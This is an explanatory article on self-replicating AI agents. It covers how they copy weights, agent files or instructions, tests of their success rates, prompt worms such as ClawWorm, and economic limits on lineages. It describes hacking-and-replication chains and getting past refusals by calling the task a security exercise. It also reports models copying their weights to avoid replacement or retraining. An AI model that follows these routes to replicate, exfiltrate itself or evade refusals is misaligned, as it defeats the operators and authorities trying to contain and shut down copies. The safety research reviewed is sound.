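# Self-replicating AI agents: how they could spread, and whether lineage records and the blocking of descendants could contain them

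## What it means for an AI agent to replicate

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. It can run programs, send messages or buy services, and use the result of one step to choose the next. An agent replicates when it produces a second working agent that runs independently of the first. If the second agent is identical, it is called a replica. The broader term offspring also includes agents whose instructions, tools or model changed during replication. A lineage is an agent together with its ancestors or descendants.

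Computer programs have copied themselves between machines since the early 1970s. An AI agent, however, can work out for itself how to get a copy running on an unfamiliar machine. In some designs, it could also pay for that machine and alter what it passes on, and each successor might then do the same. This raises the question of whether people can control a line of agents that makes its own successors, including some that nobody planned.

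### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts, and they copy in quite different ways.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a large file, and anyone who has that file can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. The agent files are a small set of text and code (instructions, memory, tools) that turns a general model into a particular agent, and they can be copied in moments.

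The third part is keys and accounts: passwords, access tokens, and the cryptographic keys that control digital money. Copying a key gives a replica access but doesn't duplicate what the key unlocks, so two replicas with the key to one wallet share its contents. The last part, a machine to run on, can't be copied, so a replica has to find, rent or take over another one. In *Dalek*, a single-author preprint that proposes a self-reproducing agent design, Xie (2026) reduces what the host must supply to execution, storage and networking. Execution has to include a separate process for the offspring. Otherwise, reproduction "degenerates into a function call", in Xie's phrase, and the offspring cannot outlive its parent.

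Definitions of a complete copy differ on whether it must include the model's weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, counts self-replication only when the agent deploys its model weights, application code and runtime environment (the supporting software that a program needs) on other machines without human supervision. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about agents that could cover their own costs, the parent transfers code, configuration, keys, policies and memory, but the copy may buy its model access from a commercial service. A copy without weights is small and easy to install on another machine, but it stops working if the company that runs the model refuses to serve it. No model provider can switch off a copy that carries its own weights, though such a copy needs far more capable hardware.

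It is also not always obvious which files belong to the agent. Code that an agent writes during a task may work immediately, but Xie points out that the file system, the deployment script or the operator determines whether that code survives a restart or reaches a copy. Two copies of the same agent can therefore inherit different files.

It seems right to say that software can replicate itself even if it depends on other people's computers. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a manuscript from artificial-life research, Hintze (2026) argues that no known organism replicates without outside help. A virus relies on its host's entire metabolism, and humans need a mate and a supply of essential amino acids. This dependence is useful for containment because people can intervene at every outside supply the software needs (hardware, model access, a means of payment).

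### Four things that go by the name of replication

Most commonly, an operator, or an agent working for one, starts more copies inside a system that the operator controls. Coding tools do this routinely when a main assistant hands parts of a job to helpers. The copies are harmless in that the operator can stop them, but they are not always weaker than the original. *AuthorityLens* (2026) scores how much of a fixed set of outcomes each assistant can bring about on its own. In OpenAI's Codex, helpers that inherit the main assistant's permissions match its score, which is 0.764 in the two more restricted modes and 1.000 with full access. In OpenCode, a helper meant only for looking through code matches the main agent at 0.896. One helper in Google's Gemini tool scores much lower, at 0.115. Unless the designer limits a helper's permissions, starting one therefore adds another agent with the same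 authority as the original.

Qu and colleagues distinguish such scaling from reproduction, in which each new instance runs independently and can itself earn, adapt and reproduce. Even a thousand helpers count only as scaling if they stop running when their operator closes the session.

An agent may also replicate because it was instructed to in a test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), for instance, the experimenters told an agent to install a full copy of a model and its surrounding software on another machine. Success is evidence that the agent can do this, but little evidence that it would try to do so unprompted, because the prompt supplied the goal.

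Most warnings are about copying without permission. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes the possibility of an agent that disregards resource quotas or orders not to proliferate, spreads across clusters of machines without authorisation and conceals that it has done so. Unsupervised copying can still be authorised, if the agent stays within a rule that its owner set in advance. Supervision may also fail to prevent unauthorised copying, because an owner who sees a copy appear may be too slow to stop it. Permission given at the start may no longer reflect what the developer wants later. The "self-sovereign" agents of Qu and colleagues start with a willing developer, who may lose interest while the copies continue to run and fund themselves.

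Changed offspring can arise in any of these cases, because the category concerns the result of replication and not who allowed it. Hintze distinguishes forms of replication by what varies between parent and offspring. An agent that copies its weight file makes a perfect copy using few resources, but a line of perfect copies cannot evolve because selection requires differences. An agent could instead train the copy further on altered material, or write a program that trains a new model from scratch. These routes take more resources, but they allow differences to arise and be inherited. Changes to the agent files require no training. A parent can rewrite the instructions or tools it passes on and leave the weights alone, so a lineage's behaviour can drift even if its model stays identical.

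A report that "an AI replicated itself" may refer to any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a successful replication test does not show whether the agent had permission to copy itself, and a tool that runs many helper agents is not evidence of escape or evolution.

### From self-reproducing automata to red lines

The theory of self-replicating machines predates AI agents. Von Neumann used the same logic to describe machines and living things in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he read at a symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. His work of that period includes a design for a machine that builds another like itself. The obvious difficulty is an infinite regress. A machine that builds from a plan must also give its offspring the plan, but a plan that contained itself would need a copy inside that copy, and so on without end.

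Von Neumann's way out was to use one description twice. In Xie's account of the design, a constructor (A) reads the description and builds what it specifies. A copier (B) duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller (C) runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the fresh description into the new machine, and starts it. A fourth component (D) does whatever other work the machine is for. The description G covers all four components but not itself, which gives the whole machine as

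$$E = (A + B + C + D) + G.$$

In this design, offspring can also differ from their parent and still reproduce. A change to the part of G that describes D leaves the building and copying machinery intact, so the next generation carries the change and can pass it on.

Part of replication is trivial for software, because a computer can both run a file and copy it. But a language model ordinarily cannot read its own weights, as Hintze notes, so the model alone cannot copy itself. With a command line and access to the right directory, it can copy the weight file like any other. In that sense replication is a capacity of the agent, so the same model may be able to replicate in one setting and not in another.

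Practical experience with self-replicating software came from computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine. An experimental program named Creeper moved between research computers in 1971, and a later version copied itself. Researchers at Xerox then built worms to do useful work across a network. The turning point came on 2 November 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that exploited flaws in common utilities. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), an internet engineering memo, calls it a self-replicating program. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* reports that it spread to thousands of machines and disrupted connections for many days.

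Morris said he had not meant the worm to be destructive. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but administrators could have faked the answer, so he made it install itself anyway about one time in seven. That rate was too high and caused most of the damage, as machines accumulated copies until they ground to a halt. Morris had no way to correct it after release. Worms of this kind use fixed methods, which defenders can study and block. Qu and colleagues argue that an adaptive agent would lack this weakness because it could revise its tactics based on what works.

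Decades later, the subject appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles drawn up around a conference on beneficial AI. Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems that recursively improve or replicate themselves in ways that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". It does not prohibit such systems or specify the measures.

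The wording became stricter in March 2024 at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bars any AI from being able to copy or upgrade itself without people's explicit approval and help. The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

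That sentence concerns what a system is able to do, so an agent that has never made an unauthorised copy could still violate it. It requires human assistance as well as approval, which would rule out an agent that does all the work alone after a person says yes. It also covers modified offspring, but only if they are about as capable as the parent or more so. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" as a red line, which is a narrower rule about conduct and permits any amount of authorised copying.

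The Beijing statement proposes national registration of large models and puts the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* presents a call to terminate an offending system immediately, "including all copies", if prevention fails. Doing so requires knowing which copies exist and where they came from.

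### Signatures, ledgers and deposits

Several proposals for keeping track of descent borrow their tools from cryptography and digital currencies, and the basic devices are simpler than their names.

A digital signature relies on a pair of matching keys, one that the holder keeps private and one that the holder publishes. The holder uses the private key to sign a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly those words, but not that the words are true or that only one party has the key. If a replica inherits its parent's private key, no one can tell its signatures from the parent's.

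A blockchain is a shared ledger maintained by many computers. They add entries in batches called blocks, and each block includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone altered an old entry, its block would no longer match the later ones and the other participants would reject the change, so no single party can rewrite the record. Entries in the ledger are called "on-chain". A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The participating computers all run it and agree on the outcome, and it can hold money and pay it out when stated conditions are met.

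A proposed standard for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, would give each agent a numbered on-chain identity, with an owner and a link to a file that describes its services. Pointers and fingerprints stay on the chain once recorded, which preserves an audit trail. The required fields do not include a parent, so the registry alone would not show which agents descend from which. The proposal also acknowledges that the registry cannot guarantee that the capabilities an agent advertises work and are not malicious.

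Stake and slashing add a penalty. Ethereum depends on validators, participants who lock up a deposit (the stake) and earn rewards for proposing and approving blocks. A validator must not sign two conflicting blocks for the same position in the chain, since that could split the ledger into rival versions. If one does, the two signatures prove it. When another participant reports them, the network's software automatically destroys part of the stake, which is called slashing, and expels the validator. This happens without a court and regardless of who the validator is.

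Most misconduct leaves no such tidy proof. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, models networks in which private owners supply services such as data storage and auditors report whether each one passed or failed. An advantage of smart contracts, in this model, is that the threat is credible: the code carries out the punishment even where a human manager might find it not worth the trouble. But the stake has to be large enough. Suppose that cheating saves a provider 10 dollars and raises its chance of failing the audit from 2 to 7 per cent. The expected extra penalty is only a twentieth of the fine, so the fine must reach 10 / 0.05 = 200 dollars before honesty pays. Qazi calls the largest such figure, across all profitable ways of cheating and all circumstances, the deterrence ratio Γ. Honest service is the best policy when

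$$\lambda S + \delta \Phi \geq \Gamma,$$

where S is the stake, λ the share of it that a failed audit forfeits, Φ the future income that a provider loses through a damaged reputation (taken at its smallest), and δ a discount for the delay.

No stake is large enough to deter cheating under pass-or-fail audits if cheating does not raise the chance of failing. A validator's double signature is one of the easiest offences to detect. But an agent that commits fraud or starts an unrecorded copy may leave nothing that a smart contract could check, in which case someone outside the ledger has to discover and report it.

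## How agents copy themselves, and how often they succeed in tests

An AI agent can spread in three ways. It can copy all its files, including its model's weights, and run the model on the new machine. It can copy only its agent files and buy access to a model from a provider. Or it can send instructions to existing agents, which then adopt its behaviour and pass the instructions on. In one recent test the weights came to about 119 GB, more than two million times the roughly 50 KB taken up by the files that define an agent.

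| | Copying the weights | Copying only the agent files | Passing on instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What has to move | Weights, supporting software and agent files | Agent files and a key that gives access to a model | A message or document |
| Size | About 119 GB in one test | About 50 KB | As little as one message |
| What the destination supplies | Enough memory and processing power to run the model | An ordinary computer with an internet connection | A running agent that reads outside text |
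| Where the chain tends to break | Finding a suitable machine, then getting the model to run on it | Paying for the machine and the model, and keeping both accounts open | The receiving agent ignores the text or doesn't save it |

Nearly all the experiments concern the first route, which is also the hardest.

### Copying the weights

To copy itself in full, an agent first needs a machine it can control. Someone may have given it access to one, or it may rent one or break into one. The agent then has to locate its model's weights, copy them to the new machine, install software that runs the model, start the model and connect the agent files to it. If any step fails, the whole attempt fails. An agent built on a closed model (one with unpublished weights) usually fails at locating the weights, because they were never on its machine.

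A copy can also get its weights from a public source instead of its parent. In a minority of the successful runs in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of models, although nobody had suggested it. If a model's weights are public, the parent may only have to send its agent files, and the new machine can download the weights itself. Blocking large transfers between the two machines would not stop this kind of copying.

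### The first full copies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the earliest of these tests in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They built agents on two models with public weights, Meta's Llama31-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen25-72B-Instruct, and gave each agent ten trials. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the Llama agent produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of its trials and the Qwen agent in 90 per cent.

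The agents had tools and a planning component that let them operate a computer. They usually started by exploring the machine to find out what they consisted of. They then made a plan, carried it out and changed it when they ran into problems, for example by killing a conflicting process or restarting the system. Pan and colleagues also tried two more elaborate scenarios. In one, the agent had to notice that it was about to be shut down and copy itself before that happened. In the other, it had to make a copy that would make further copies.

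Ten trials are too few to estimate either rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 76 per cent for the Llama agent and from about 60 to 98 per cent for the Qwen agent, so the difference between them may be partly due to chance. The agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to, and the destination was easy to reach because the agents already had access to it.

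Pan and colleagues conclude that both systems have crossed the red line on self-replication. This seems a fair reading of the Beijing statement, since the agents could copy themselves without help once they had started.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), widened the test to 32 systems. Eleven copied themselves, including some with models of only 14 billion parameters. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70 per cent of its attempts. Size matters because models with fewer than about 40 billion parameters can run on a high-end consumer graphics card.

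The follow-up contrasts its results with earlier evaluations, which had split replication into subtasks and found that models lacked the planning and persistence for some of them. The results differ partly because the evaluations defined full replication differently. The Fudan agents did not have to obtain a machine or break into one, which may well be the hardest part outside a laboratory.

### Testing the steps separately

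RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers more of the replication process by testing its parts. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting model weights out of a developer's storage, installing copies on other machines, and keeping those copies running for a long time. For instance, an agent might have to set up a copy that can itself set up another. The tasks ran in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies where possible.

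Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. They were good at obtaining computing power from cloud companies but poor at installing copies of themselves on it and keeping them there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 task families.

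That score is generous because it gives the model ten attempts at each task and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. By this measure, a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt would solve a task more than half the time. The measure may still be right for a determined attacker who can easily try again, but it is less useful for assessing an agent that would be detected if it failed.

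The institute's scores have since risen from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. These are success rates on separate tasks, not on full replication. If a full replication took six steps and an agent had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all six about 5 per cent of the time. It could do better by noticing its mistakes and retrying, or worse if one step was far harder than the rest.

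Component tests are therefore better at ruling replication out than at predicting it. If a model can't rent a server or start a copy, it probably can't replicate under the same conditions. But a model that can do each step separately may still fail when it has to do them all in sequence, and only a test of the whole process would reveal this.

### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran such a test and published it in May 2026 as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Unlike in the Fudan tests, the agent had to break into the destination machine. The researchers put the agent on one machine and installed a web application on a second, which they had built with a security flaw. In a single prompt, they told the agent to take control of the second machine and install a working model and the agent software there. A run counted as a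 success if the new model answered requests. The researchers tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the installation, and carried out more than 1,000 runs across the project.

Agents sometimes refused the task, and the paper's main figures leave those runs out. The last column of this table puts them back in.

| Model behind the agent | Weights it installed | Working copies, without refusals | Share of all runs |
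| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
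| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose from 6 per cent for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights across in only 8 and ended with a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs, moved the weights in all 35 and ended with a working copy in 29. The newer model was better at installing software on an unfamiliar machine, and better hacking had little to do with the improvement. Opus 4 broke in every time, which also suggests that the targets were very easy.

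Agents that run on Claude reach the model over the internet and could not copy it, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 per cent measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another developer's model on a machine it has broken into. The new agent would run on Qwen3.5-122B, which did the same job in only 19 per cent of runs, so it would not inherit its parent's skill. The Qwen agents copied their own weights, so their lower figures are better evidence of self-replication in the strict sense.

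The Qwen agents often failed partway through. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs. It then had to hand the installation to a second agent, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once and a single agent would have exceeded that limit. It started the second agent in 15 runs. That agent found the weights in 12 of them and produced a working copy in 9. The paper attributes most failures after the handoff to the text limit and to slow transfers rather than a lack of ability. But an agent outside the laboratory would face the same limits, so it seems right to count these as failures.

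Excluding refusals raises the success rate of some models considerably. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs. It succeeded in 33 per cent of the remaining runs, or 15 per cent of all runs. Qwen3.5-122B refused even more often, in 77 of 124 runs. The rates that exclude refusals are more relevant to somebody who deliberately builds a worm. Refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often get around them by describing the task as a security exercise or a safety evaluation. Anyone with a model's weights can also train the refusals out of it.

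The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a machine after a successful run, started the new Qwen3.5-122B agent from there and gave it a different target. Excluding refusals, 19 per cent of runs succeeded at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The agents gained control of the later targets more often than the first, but their installations failed more often. Multiplying the three rates suggests that a chain of three copies would succeed about once in a thousand tries if each agent had one attempt. This figure is rough because the targets differed and a real agent could try again.

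The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better in a more realistic demonstration. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the agent on the Canadian machine one prompt. It broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and software there, passed on the prompt and started the new agent, which did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. The prompt contained no exploit code or information about later targets, but the researchers had arranged the machines so that each agent would find the next target under the same name. The paper reports one completed chain for this set-up, which shows that such a chain is possible, but it gives no success rate.

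Each target had one easily exploited flaw and none of the usual defences, such as firewalls and intrusion detection. They also stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist cited in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

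The Palisade researchers think the main bottleneck is probably finding a suitable machine, though they did not test this. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, powerful data-centre processors that cost 5 to 8 dollars an hour to rent as a pair. The smaller Qwen3.6 models can run on a single older processor for 1 to 2 dollars an hour. Few servers on the open internet have such hardware, and an agent would have to find one that was also vulnerable.

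In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, described the result as "a worm with a planner attached". That seems about right, though the planner sets these agents apart from an ordinary worm. They chose their own way in and used several methods to transfer and set up the model.

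Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, at institutions including the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, built a worm that devises a separate attack for each machine it encounters. It uses the machines it takes over either to run an open-weight model or to reach more targets, so it needs far fewer powerful machines than a worm whose every copy has to host its own model. In a contained test, it spread across a network of Linux and Windows computers and smaller connected devices.

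### Small models on household devices

In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Their evidence comes from separate experiments, each covering a different part of the problem.

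In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. This is good evidence of adaptability, but not all nine types were household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, they included servers and specialised processors from Google and AMD, as well as Apple computers and a gaming PC.

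In another test, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across fifteen television boxes, which cost about 55 dollars each, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one), so a reply of 300 tokens would take nearly 13 minutes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that this model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new host, and that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51. By comparison, a conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes.

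Even a huge number of such devices would provide little computing power. Two million boxes running the 26-billion-parameter model in groups of fifteen could support about 133,000 instances of it. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the combined output of these instances would roughly match that of 40 H100s. Tom's Hardware notes that the constant traffic between boxes sharing a model would be easy to detect. But Zhou and Freeman say that a real replicator might mix in better hardware or leave many of its machines without a model.

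The remaining experiment tested the whole sequence on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers put an agent on one machine, and it had to find the others, transfer files to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence by itself. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They could also ask a larger model for help but did not make good use of it.

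GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than 1 TB, so it could not run on the imitation devices. It directed everything from a separate server and installed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is in the size range of the models that failed to complete the sequence. As in Palisade's tests of closed models, a capable model installed a much weaker one. The server was a central point that someone could have switched off, which Zhou and Freeman warn a real replicator would lack.

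The agents also barely had to break in, because the researchers had left an entrance on each device that required no login. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (Dispute Index, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman themselves describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread and that the targets were open. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed (post quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

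Kurtzer is right that no model in these experiments copied itself. His objection that the agents were told to spread seems weaker, because the researchers were testing ability and would learn little from an agent that never tried. The more serious gap is that no single system has combined the necessary abilities. A small model can set up a model on varied hardware, a medium-sized one can run very slowly on cheap boxes, and a very large one can direct the spread. The warning would come true only if one model were small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to do the whole task.

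Zhou and Freeman expect this soon. They track small models on an index of general ability and roughly estimate that one with around 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. Their expectation also depends on a small model with the same general score being equally good at replicating. A model of that size would still have to run at something like the speeds measured on the television boxes.

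Outside experts disagree more about how much the tests matter than about where the technology is heading. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed summer 2027 as the time to become really worried.

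Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to arrive. But he told Engadget that adaptability is not new in itself. Mirai, malware that took over routers and cameras in 2016, already worked on several kinds of processor. A person had to prepare it for each one, and an AI model could automate that work. Bailey does not think Anthropic's tests showed this convincingly, and he expects the main effect to be on attackers' and defenders' costs.

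### Copying without an order to do so

There is less evidence on whether models would try to copy themselves without being told to, and it is more mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reviews some of it. In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned they would be replaced.

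Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. However, the researchers had supplied the motive and the opportunity. UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations during the same years that models' scores on its replication tests rose sharply.

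Agents' ability to copy themselves therefore seems to have grown faster than any general tendency to do so. Some situations do lead them to do it, however, and an agent's operator might create such a situation by accident.

### Copying only the agent files

An agent that rents its model can skip the most difficult steps. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 online post, describes how this could work for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant program. The program sends relevant text from the agent's files to a language model with each request. Another machine with the same program and files, and a key to a model, will therefore run effectively the same agent.

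To replicate, the agent has to obtain a machine, install the public program, copy its files and supply a working key. It doesn't need a graphics processor, and a 50 KB transfer would hardly stand out in ordinary network traffic. Over a slow connection of 1 megabit per second, the files would transfer in less than half a second, while 119 GB would take about 11 days.

The copy also keeps its parent's abilities. In Palisade's tests, a Claude agent that copied model weights produced a less capable Qwen agent, but a Claude agent that copies only its own files can produce a copy that still uses Claude. An agent that runs on a strong closed model can therefore make either weaker copies that no provider can switch off or equally capable copies that depend on a provider.

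The hosting company can also cut off such offspring, and their money can run out. If several copies share one key to a model, cancelling that key stops them all. To be independent, each copy needs its own source of access, which means opening an account, stealing a key or paying somebody who has one. An agent could also move to a different provider, since another model can read the same text files, but it might then behave differently or be less capable.

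The Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic experiments all involved copying weights, so they give no success rate for this route. RepliBench is more informative because, apart from extracting weights, it tests skills this kind of agent would still need, such as obtaining resources and keeping its copies running. The models in that study were good at obtaining computing power but poor at persistence, which suggests that starting a copy may be easier than keeping it running. A rented copy also costs money for as long as it runs.

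### Passing on instructions

An agent can also spread without a new machine by persuading other agents to behave as it does. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so an agent may follow something in an email or web page that looks like an instruction. If the instruction includes an order to pass itself on, it can spread from agent to agent like a chain letter.

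In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated what they called an AI worm, which spread between applications that look up stored documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. An application stored a message containing the worm, retrieved it while preparing a reply, and copied the worm into that reply, which went to the next recipient. The worm did not copy any model weights, and the agents at both ends stayed on their owners' machines.

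The 2026 preprint *ClawWorm* tests self-replication in OpenClaw agents. A single message leads an agent to add new instructions to its own configuration, where they remain in force after a restart. The agent then sends the instructions to other agents it encounters. The preprint reports high success rates and spread over several steps, all in a closed test environment that the researchers controlled.

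Whether this counts as replication is debatable. The receiving agent already existed and may keep its own memory, tools and model, so only part of the sender's files spreads. But if the instructions replace enough of what was there, the receiving agent behaves like a copy of the sender and runs independently of it.

The text keeps spreading only if the receiving agent reads it, obeys it, saves it and can contact other agents, so a defence at any of these steps could stop it. A model may recognise the text as an attack, or the agent program may require the owner's consent before changing its configuration. A change to a widely used agent program could protect many agents at once.

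An infection that gets through needs few resources of its own, because it uses the receiving agent's permissions and accounts, and the owner pays for the model and the machine. The owner can remove the infection by restoring the old configuration, but any neighbouring agent that still carries the instructions could send them again.

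## When a population of copies grows and when it dies out

A working copy may last only a day before somebody removes it or it runs out of money for the machine and model it uses. A lineage grows only if it produces working copies faster than it loses them, so a successful replication test doesn't show whether a population of such agents would last.

### Agents that pay their own way

In their preprint on self-sovereign agents, Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. At Level 1, an agent uses tools and works through long tasks, but a person supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. That person can stop it by ending the program or cancelling its credentials. A Level 2 agent controls its own money, for example through a digital wallet, and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one host or one account, so the company that provides it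 can shut the agent down however much money it has.

At Level 3, the agent can rent a new machine, move its keys, policies and memory there, and carry on without help, so losing one machine no longer ends the lineage. A Level 4 agent also changes its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change. It tests each change first and undoes it if results get worse. Qu and colleagues assume that even this agent keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as earning money or surviving for a long time.

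Real agents don't have to climb these levels in order. The agents in Palisade's tests installed models on machines they had broken into without earning anything, so they had part of Level 3 without Level 2. The order makes more sense for an agent that pays for its machines. Such an agent reaches Level 2 when

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}},$$

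where 𝔼[V] is its expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs over the same period are those of running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing work that failed.

An agent needs a surplus both to survive and to replicate. If it only breaks even on average and has a small reserve, a run of bad weeks will eventually bankrupt it. If a copy makes a profit of s dollars a day and setting up another costs B dollars, it can afford at most s/B new copies a day. With a profit of 5 dollars a day and a set-up cost of 50 dollars, it can afford at most one new copy every ten days.

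### What agents earn

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought that agents still struggled to support themselves. As part of their evidence, they cited a 2.5 per cent success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. That figure is now out of date.

To score the index, human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. In the newer results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, nearly double the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

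These scores allow a rough check of the break-even condition. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects worth 144,000 dollars in total, which is about 600 dollars each. The professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or about 25 hours per project. If a client paid 600 dollars for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, the expected payment per attempt would be 600 dollars times the success rate.

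| Model | Success rate | Expected payment per attempt | Spending cap per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

The Center for AI Safety set the caps high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects. Fable 5 would cover its costs if it spent less than 95 dollars on an average project, which seems possible. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the expected payment would have been only 15 dollars.

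This calculation favours the agents by assuming that they are given work. A freelancer has to find clients, pay the platform's fees and maintain a good rating, which would be hard for one who failed on five jobs out of six. But an agent could choose its jobs, whereas in the index it has to attempt all of them. Success rates did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer, so an agent might do better by choosing large jobs, if they pay more and its own costs don't rise as quickly as the pay.

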